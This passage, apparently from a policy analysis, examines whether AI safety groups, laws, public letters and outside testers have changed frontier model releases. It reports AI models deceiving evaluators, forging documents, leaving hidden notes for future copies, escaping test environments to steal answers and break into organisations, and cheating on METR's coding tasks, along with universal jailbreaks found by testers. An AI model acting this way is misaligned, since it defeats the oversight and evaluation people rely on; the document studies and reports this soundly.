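The rule was very lenient. Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43%. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 reached 49% that November, and xAI released it. xAI may have trained an earlier version of either model further because it failed, in which case MASK did shape a release, but the company has not reported doing so. A limit of 10% would have been a much better test of whether xAI would delay a release because of a benchmark score.

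Humanity's Last Exam is better known and has less to do with safety. Nearly a thousand specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, and the leading models scored below 10% when it came out. Google lists its models' scores in Gemini model cards, and xAI featured the exam prominently when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. Companies like to publish these scores because a high one helps sell the model, so if the exam affects release timing at all, it gives them a reason to release sooner. CAIS can fairly reply that governments and the public need to know how fast AI is improving.

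The exam does include one measurement relevant to safety, a model's confidence in its wrong answers. The first models CAIS tested were badly overconfident.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already done, such as making a 3D animation or an architectural plan. In the first results, the best agent completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. That finding is relevant to the debate about jobs, but it is hard to see how it would lead a developer to change a release.

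The CAIS dashboard covers only models that are already public. CAIS researchers had a more promising role as co-authors of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic used it as one of many tests before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic added the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make a weapon. The virology test was a small part of the evidence, and SecureBio deserves most of the credit for the test.

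No developer appears to have announced that it held back a model because of a score on any of these benchmarks.

### The attempt to write a law

CAIS came closest to lasting power over AI releases through a California bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The CAIS Action Fund sponsored the bill with two other advocacy groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that helps write a bill and campaigns for it.

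SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026.

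Under SB 1047, a company would still have made the first judgment itself, because the bill did not require anyone's approval before a launch. But a court could later have examined that judgment. In the previous section's inequality, the bill would mostly have raised L, the company's loss if it released a dangerous model and someone found out.

The bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Anthropic asked for changes. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The amended text passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

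Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted a law to consider where people would use a model. The objection has some merit, since a cheap model used in a hospital can do harm, and a rule based on computing power would not cover it. But that is an odd reason to have no rule for the largest models, which were the most likely to have dangerous new abilities.

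Newsom then asked for advice from a group of academics led in part by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and more outside evaluation, and Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, to follow much of it. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It kept SB 1047's computing-power threshold, whistleblower protections and a duty to report serious incidents, and it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It left out the ban on releasing a model that carries an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement and the yearly audit.

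SB 53 shares an author, much of its text and two sponsors with SB 1047, which is stronger evidence of influence than timing alone. The CAIS Action Fund sponsored only SB 1047, but it is reasonable to say that CAIS helped bring about SB 53. OpenAI wrote its current governance framework partly to comply with Californian law, so the effect extends to companies' written policies. The effect on releases is weaker, because the provision in SB 1047 that could have stopped a release is not in SB 53, and the leading developers already had safety frameworks.

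Similar ideas have since appeared in Congress. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* (August 2026) reports that two members of the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. This resembles the shutdown clause of SB 1047, but the members may not have taken it from California. They had a more recent reason to act, since AI models had escaped from their developers' tests that summer.

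### The MisAnthropic Statement

In November 2026 CAIS turned against Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the center's first statement. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that suits it.

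In its announcement that day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said it had "joined a rare coalition" in signing the statement. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that CAIS had led it, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS.

The announcement adds some detail to the charges. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that CAIS objects that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The changes Anthropic sought to SB 1047 fit the last charge, although the company eventually gave the bill cautious support.

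The signers come from many fields, and some hold opposing views on how fast to build AI. They include Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on AI, the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed, as did the leaders of PauseAI, who want development to stop. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had by 24 November, by CAIS's own count.

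Hendrycks presented this variety as a strength, saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The variety does make it harder for Anthropic to dismiss the signers as one faction. But they are close to the opposite of what Haas calls an epistemic community, whose members share values and beliefs about causes. Verdon and the leaders of PauseAI could not have agreed on whether Anthropic should hold back any model, let alone how long it should hold back its next one. So the statement doesn't mention a model, a test or a delay, and Anthropic could comply with it only by becoming a different sort of company.

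Reputation is the remaining way the statement might work, and the share sale tested this unusually well because investors put a price on Anthropic the next day. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares, priced at $83, opened at $111.50. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that they ended the day at just over $97, while the main American stock indexes fell to their lowest in seven months.

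Press reports differ on the company's resulting value. Bhuiyan (2026) gives $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, while Nolan (2026) gives about $1.76 trillion in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The larger figure fits better with the initial valuation of $1.5 trillion that Hiscott and Hendrycks give, since a 17% rise would bring it to roughly $1.76 trillion.

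By 28 November, Nolan reports, Anthropic's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. The fall came after the statement, but nothing else links the two. Investors could read the statement before the first trade and still paid a third more than the offer price. They had also already read the prospectus, in which Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A statement that Anthropic's work is dangerous gave them little new information, although the charge of hypocrisy may have been new to some.

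Anthropic does not seem to have answered the signers directly. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision, but did not mention the statement. Employees may matter more than investors. Anthropic recruited most of its early staff from people worried about AI risk, and Nolan describes prominent members of that community breaking with the company before the share sale. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If such views made it hard for Anthropic to hire good researchers, its managers would have a practical reason to change course. Any effect on hiring would take months to appear, and the statement is less than three weeks old, so nobody can yet link it to a later release.

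### Other public appeals

The Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March 2023 contained a far more specific request than any CAIS statement. Its signers, eventually more than 30,000, asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

The companies did not pause after the letter, although none released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the next six months. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but he presented this as the company's existing plan and complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. Musk signed the letter about two weeks after incorporating xAI. Rivals took more than six months to catch up with GPT-4, so the timing of releases alone is weak evidence that the letter had an effect.

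The institute went further in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Hinton and Bengio signed this superintelligence statement, along with Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and the number of signatures later passed 100,000. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new flagship models the following month. Those releases didn't defy the statement, because none of the models was a superintelligence, but none of the companies gave up its research towards one. The statement showed that the worry had spread well beyond computer science, but it has had no visible effect on products.

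Employees have more leverage than celebrities, since a company can't build a model without them. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. They warned that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research, with AI systems building their successors too quickly for people to oversee. But they addressed the US government rather than their employers. As the Center for AI Safety summarises the argument, no single company or country can easily slow down while competitors race ahead, and an agreement to slow down together needs a way to check that everyone is keeping to it. The signers therefore asked the government to support work on the "technical and governance tools" for such an agreement.

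This position is coherent, but it meant that the letter contained no request to hold back a model. Ten days later OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, more likely because of an earlier accident that had already given it reason to tighten its security than because of the letter. On 16 July Hugging Face had reported an attack on its systems, and OpenAI then admitted that its own models were responsible. They had broken out of a closed test environment and stolen the answers to a test of hacking ability. Anthropic checked its records and found that its models had broken into three organisations since April.

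The same problem arises with a bill introduced that summer, the Frontier Act, which is reported in the newsletter that describes the letter. The bill would let the government suspend the development, deployment or internal use of models posing an "imminent catastrophic risk", a direct power over releases that is stronger than anything in SB 1047. There is no good reason to credit the letter with the bill, because the two appeared at about the same time and the accident came before the letter.

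In September the warnings came from people who could have delayed a model themselves. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said on resigning from Anthropic that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Within days, Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown. In CAIS's newsletter, *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) attribute a surge of public attention to AI risk first to Coxon's post and then to the executives. CAIS has no obvious reason to exaggerate someone else's success, and if they are right, Coxon's resignation did more for public awareness than most of the letters.

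The Center for AI Safety's newsletter of 29 September lists the start of a US–China dialogue on AI, and its newsletter of 13 October lists an accord between the White House and six AI companies. Both came after the executives' calls, but that timing is again the only evidence here that the calls helped bring them about.

The effect on products is mixed. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 later in September but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's 14-day limit on using a new model to help build the next one burdens the company, but it applies to Anthropic's own research, so customers might notice only that the next model arrives slightly later.

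## Whether AI experts agree, and how independent they are

Expert bodies often claim to speak for many more people than their own staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting the race to build such systems, relies on a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) could be catastrophic. It cites the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, the opinions of Yoshua Bengio and several chief executives, and a survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But the statement's signers selected themselves, and 38% is a minority. The survey is the best of this evidence because its organisers wrote to researchers without knowing their views.

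### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group known for its interest in existential risk, ran that survey in 2023. According to its *FAQ*, the group invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, left risk out of the invitation and paid people to reply. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a broader group of authors an open-ended question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The newest figures come from a standing panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

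| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 researchers, 15% of those invited | Chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, or 10% in one version |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 researchers, about 4% of those invited | The one thing that most worries them about AI | Malicious use 10.6%, existential risk 3.4% |
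| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 experts, over three rounds | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 of the risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The two survey results are compatible, although people quote the first to show that AI researchers fear extinction and the second to show that they don't. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The 3.4% is also a narrow count, because other researchers named alignment and control, advanced AI or the loss of human agency. Those categories add up to another 7%, with some overlap. Karanam, who coded most of the answers, warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential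 threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story".

Most of the people approached for each survey did not take part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The answers they analysed came from 4,260 of 99,516 people, or 4.3%. AI Impacts had a higher response rate. Its respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median answer of 5%, which makes it unlikely that the result came from worried researchers being keener to take part. But it is also a reason not to rely on the number, since people who have barely considered a question are mostly guessing.

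Small changes in wording can greatly change experts' answers. In the AI Impacts survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this 69-year gap among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective.

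The alarming figures from Saeri and colleagues depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Their definition covers more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is about what a very destructive hurricane costs. Their experts gave a 21.5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered only the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and gave a 1% chance of that by 2030 even if AI advances rapidly. The two estimates don't contradict each other, but a campaigner could cite only the one that helped their case.

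The Delphi method is meant to move experts toward agreement, and the panel did agree on some points, such as that developers and governments bear most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. But the experts disagreed about which risks were most concerning. When each chose three top concerns from the 24 risks, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

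*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Less than a year later, in September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI's agents had solved one of the problems. Experts who underestimate the pace of AI by that much may also recommend safeguards too late.

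### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 summit to get a shared account of the science. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A team of more than 30 people writes the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior academics, companies, charities and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The nominating countries include China but not the United States. Reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Hendrycks reviewed it informally.

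The International AI Safety Report is a careful review of research, but citing it as the agreed conclusions of a hundred experts overstates it. Its writers accept comments "where appropriate" and decide the final text. Nobody votes on the findings, and the report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including its chair, Bengio.

Bengio and colleagues match their wording to the strength of the evidence. They treat harm from AI-generated media as well documented, report that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs, and judge that current systems lack the abilities needed to escape human control for good. They used evidence published before December 2025. The following summer, models broke out of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI regained control of them, so the judgment about escape may well stand, but it is less reassuring than it was in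 February 2026. A yearly report can't keep up with companies that launch models every few weeks.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations. For example, Bengio and colleagues explain that keeping AI out of critical settings may deprive people of its benefits, while wide use may be dangerous if safeguards fail. This restraint probably helps keep so many governments involved, but it also means that a company will find a good account of the dangers without a recommendation on whether to launch.

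### What should delay a product

Two contributors to the report, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, object to restricting access to AI models, partly because that concentrates power in a few companies. They would leave most models on sale and put most defences where an attack would do its damage. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations adopted them slowly. They expect AI to be adopted slowly too, which would give society time to adapt.

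Experts could accept the same test result and agree on the danger, yet still disagree about whether to release a model. For example, SecureBio found that one version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help people evade the checks on DNA orders. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic would want OpenAI to hold the model until it had fixed this. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably care more about whether the DNA manufacturers' checks were any good, since an attacker can always find another model.

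The events of 2026 don't settle this argument. AI produced mathematical results much sooner than most of the forecasting panel expected, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about how slowly people put such abilities to use. The break-ins that summer are harder to reconcile with their view. The models did the damage during their developers' own tests, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption didn't prevent it.

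Other critics would delay products for different reasons. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on language models, replied that the letter ignored harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking artists' work. They wanted companies to document their training data and answer for what their systems produce. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly complain that AI safety has favoured speculative risks over immediate and unequal ones. Bengio and colleagues gave such critics some grounds for complaint when they limited the 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which they now leave largely to a United Nations panel.

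Most experts agree that AI carries serious risks, and many agree on who should reduce them. As far as their published results show, none of the four surveys included a question about which test result should stop a launch. The closest question came from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Respondents were predicting what governments would do, so one who thought such a restriction foolish could have given the same answer.

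### Who pays the expert bodies

In its early years, CAIS relied on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The foundation ended its support in October 2023 with an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, meant to last about a year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. Bloomberg reported that CAIS had also received $6.5 million in 2022 from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November.

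Much of the field still depends on the same foundation, Coefficient Giving. It donated $400 million to AI safety in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a safety research group, lists Coefficient Giving first among its principal supporters. Next are Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

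These donors don't sell AI models, but they have ties to companies that do. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, went to work there in 2025. These ties don't show that any grant came with conditions, but they do mean that a group planning to criticize Anthropic has to consider what its funders will think. By the bulletin's count, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, also expects to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. The foundation owns a large share of the company, so its wealth rises when OpenAI sells more.

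Consortia have the clearest conflict of interest. AI developers run and fund the Frontier Model Forum, and the Partnership on AI's board has as many directors from companies as from nonprofits.

Hendrycks has also had ties to AI companies. He became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 and to Scale AI in 2024, each for a salary of one dollar. Scale AI also built benchmarks with CAIS. He co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. In July 2024, while the CAIS Action Fund was campaigning for SB 1047, the news site Pirate Wires pointed out that Gray Swan might profit from the outside audits in the bill. Hendrycks then gave up his shares.

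That was a good response to the financial conflict, but an unpaid adviser can still have loyalties. The MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026 singles out Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin also signed it. The accusations should be judged on the evidence, and many signers have no connection to xAI, but readers should have been told about Hendrycks's. The statement's website lists him only as the executive director of CAIS.

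Hendrycks reportedly said that some safety groups had declined to sign *The MisAnthropic Statement* because they feared losing relationships or funding. The 92 names displayed on its website are consistent with this. They include the heads of campaigning groups such as ControlAI, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody listed as working for METR, Apollo Research or SecureBio, which need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. Testers may also have not signed because they want to look impartial, or because they think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Hendrycks's account is plausible, but it is unproven without refusal letters or the names of the groups that declined.

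### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, often by making it harder for smaller companies to compete. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had used the same term for Amodei's latest legislative plan. Some people who don't share Sacks's politics share some of his suspicion. In a September Associated Press story that PBS News carried, experts and former government evaluators said that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

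Amodei replied in 2025 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53, which the company supported, exempts firms with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its strictest requirements. His reply answers the claim about start-ups fairly well but not the claim about terms, because a large company can also gain from a law that only requires what it already does.

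In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen extended the charge to safety advocates, using a comparison with alcohol prohibition. Bootleggers had profited from a ban that Baptists sincerely campaigned for. On this account, CAIS could believe what it publishes and still be useful to the biggest developers. Testing the charge therefore means checking which companies wanted the rules, since CAIS's sincerity would not disprove it.

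The evidence mostly suggests that CAIS is independent of the leading AI developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which CAIS supported, and Anthropic came round to it only after it was amended. This suggests that most of them did not see the bill as benefiting them. CAIS has since accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which is very close to what Sacks says, although CAIS wants stricter rules and Sacks wants fewer.

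The critics have financial interests too. Sacks and Andreessen are venture capitalists, and Andreessen's firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that raised more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws on AI. Financial interests are a good reason to check the arguments of investors at least as much as those of charities.

### Whom expert bodies answer to

CAIS has no members who could vote out its leaders, so in practice it answers to its board and donors. A consortium answers to its member organisations. UK AISI answers to ministers, and through them to British voters. AI users and the general public, whom Saeri and colleagues' panel judged most vulnerable to AI, have no formal say in most of these bodies.

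This matters more because experts and the public view AI differently. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey the year before. But experts seem more worried about disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the median member of the public gave 35%. A body that represented expert opinion perfectly would therefore still misrepresent the public, probably by worrying more than the public does about catastrophe and less about whether the products are worth having. When researchers were asked about their greatest worry, only 0.1% of the answers mentioned the lack of public involvement.

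The experts are also a narrow group. In the same survey, 81% were men, and more than a third worked in the United States or Britain. The United Nations has tried to include a broader group by drawing its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from all five of its regions. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, covers human rights, culture and child safety as well as security, and the panel plans further consultations. Its main warning, that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's abilities, is similar to what CAIS says. This is some evidence that the worry extends beyond one group of American and British researchers, although Bengio helped to present this report too.

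Disclosure would be an easy way to fix part of the problem. An expert body could publish its donors, its staff's shares and advisory posts, the value of any free access to models, and whether a developer could change a report before publication. Saeri and colleagues do some of this, stating that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for their study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the results, and that some panellists may work for organisations with an interest in AI. But the ratings are anonymous, so readers can't check whether those panellists gave milder answers. Anonymity encourages honest ratings, so the best compromise may be to publish separate results for panellists with and without ties to developers.

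Public consultation is better suited to questions of value. Requests for written comments, like those from the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, mostly attract people who are paid to write them. A sample of ordinary people is harder for them to dominate. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the result. A similar group could not tell whether a model helps someone make a toxin, but it could consider how much of that risk to accept in return for a better medical assistant, a question on which experts have no special authority.

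## Whether outside testers can find enough, early enough, to change a release

Outside testers can examine a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before release and tell the developer something new while there is still time to act on it. What they find depends on how much the developer lets them see, how long they have, and whether the model behaves in tests as it would with customers.

### From invitation to published report

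An evaluation usually begins when a developer invites a tester. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. METR worked with OpenAI or Anthropic on 12 of them. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested after release without the companies' involvement.

Contracts can also limit what testers publish. In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model, under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR (2026) describes an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR made no changes to its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation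 as "robust formal oversight", which is unusually frank for an organisation that needs OpenAI's goodwill.

The developer also chooses which version of the model to supply. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Testers need a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and one with safeguards to measure what a customer could get from it. They also need the final version, because findings about an early one may not apply to the released model. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, which METR could not have discovered by giving the model tasks.

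Testers then have days or weeks. SecureBio had 22 days between first access and the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, and sent its first findings after four. Short evaluations are better at finding faults that appear quickly than at measuring what an agent can do with plenty of time and money. UK AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A tester with a small budget may therefore report that a model can't do something that a patient attacker could make it do.

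Interpreting the results is harder still. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to know whether training merely taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. A tester can report how often a model deceived its users in trials, but there is no accepted rate above which a company should cancel the launch.

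The developer usually reviews an outside tester's report before publication. Anthropic's terms changed considerably in the autumn of 2026. When METR staff reviewed part of the company's August Risk Report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic did neither and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers had worked from the Risk Report alone.

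On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that this gives six researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports but may require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

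These terms are much better, but they don't let the public see what the testers see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it reasonably wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing important evidence that it could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but they can't check that judgment against the redacted evidence.

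### What testers found and what developers did

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version in situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. According to Anthropic's system card, that version deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. It tried, for example, to forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, although these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

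Anthropic did not release that version. But it attributed most of the behaviour to a fault it was already working on, which made early versions too willing to follow harmful instructions, and it considered the fault largely fixed by launch. Apollo's advice probably did not cause the repair, though it may have made it more urgent or thorough. The published assessment covered only the early version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests of the final one.

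The two government testers had clearer success in 2025, when they worked on safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI described the collaborations as voluntary and ongoing. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take control of a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, although the product was already public. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic reported that one flaw the government testers found led it to restructure its safeguards, because fixing that flaw alone would have left similar ones open.

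This work went well partly because it lasted months. The testers knew a good deal about how the safeguards worked and could test them again after each repair. The companies also had little to lose, since a fix that takes a few days hardly affects the launch date.

UK AISI had a similar effect on GPT-5.6 in 2026. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests within hours. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release on 9 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. The company may have had more time to do this because the US government had asked it to start with a limited preview, as the center's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports.

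Such repairs usually make an attack harder without making it impossible. In December 2025 the British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The added time helps prevent casual misuse but does little to stop someone willing to spend a weekend on an attack.

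When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted the model's cheating. METR was estimating the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden information about the expected answer.

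| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the general trend in AI and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. The independent tester therefore relied partly on the developer's numbers to answer one of the most serious questions about the model. OpenAI released the model, and METR had not advised against it.

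METR took some comfort from OpenAI having noticed and reported the misbehaviour, reasoning that worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. That is sensible for a model that cheats openly, but METR added that it would worry more if a later model seemed better behaved, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. To find out, testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't give them. The problem also extends beyond one company's model. In July, UK AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because its detector may miss cases.

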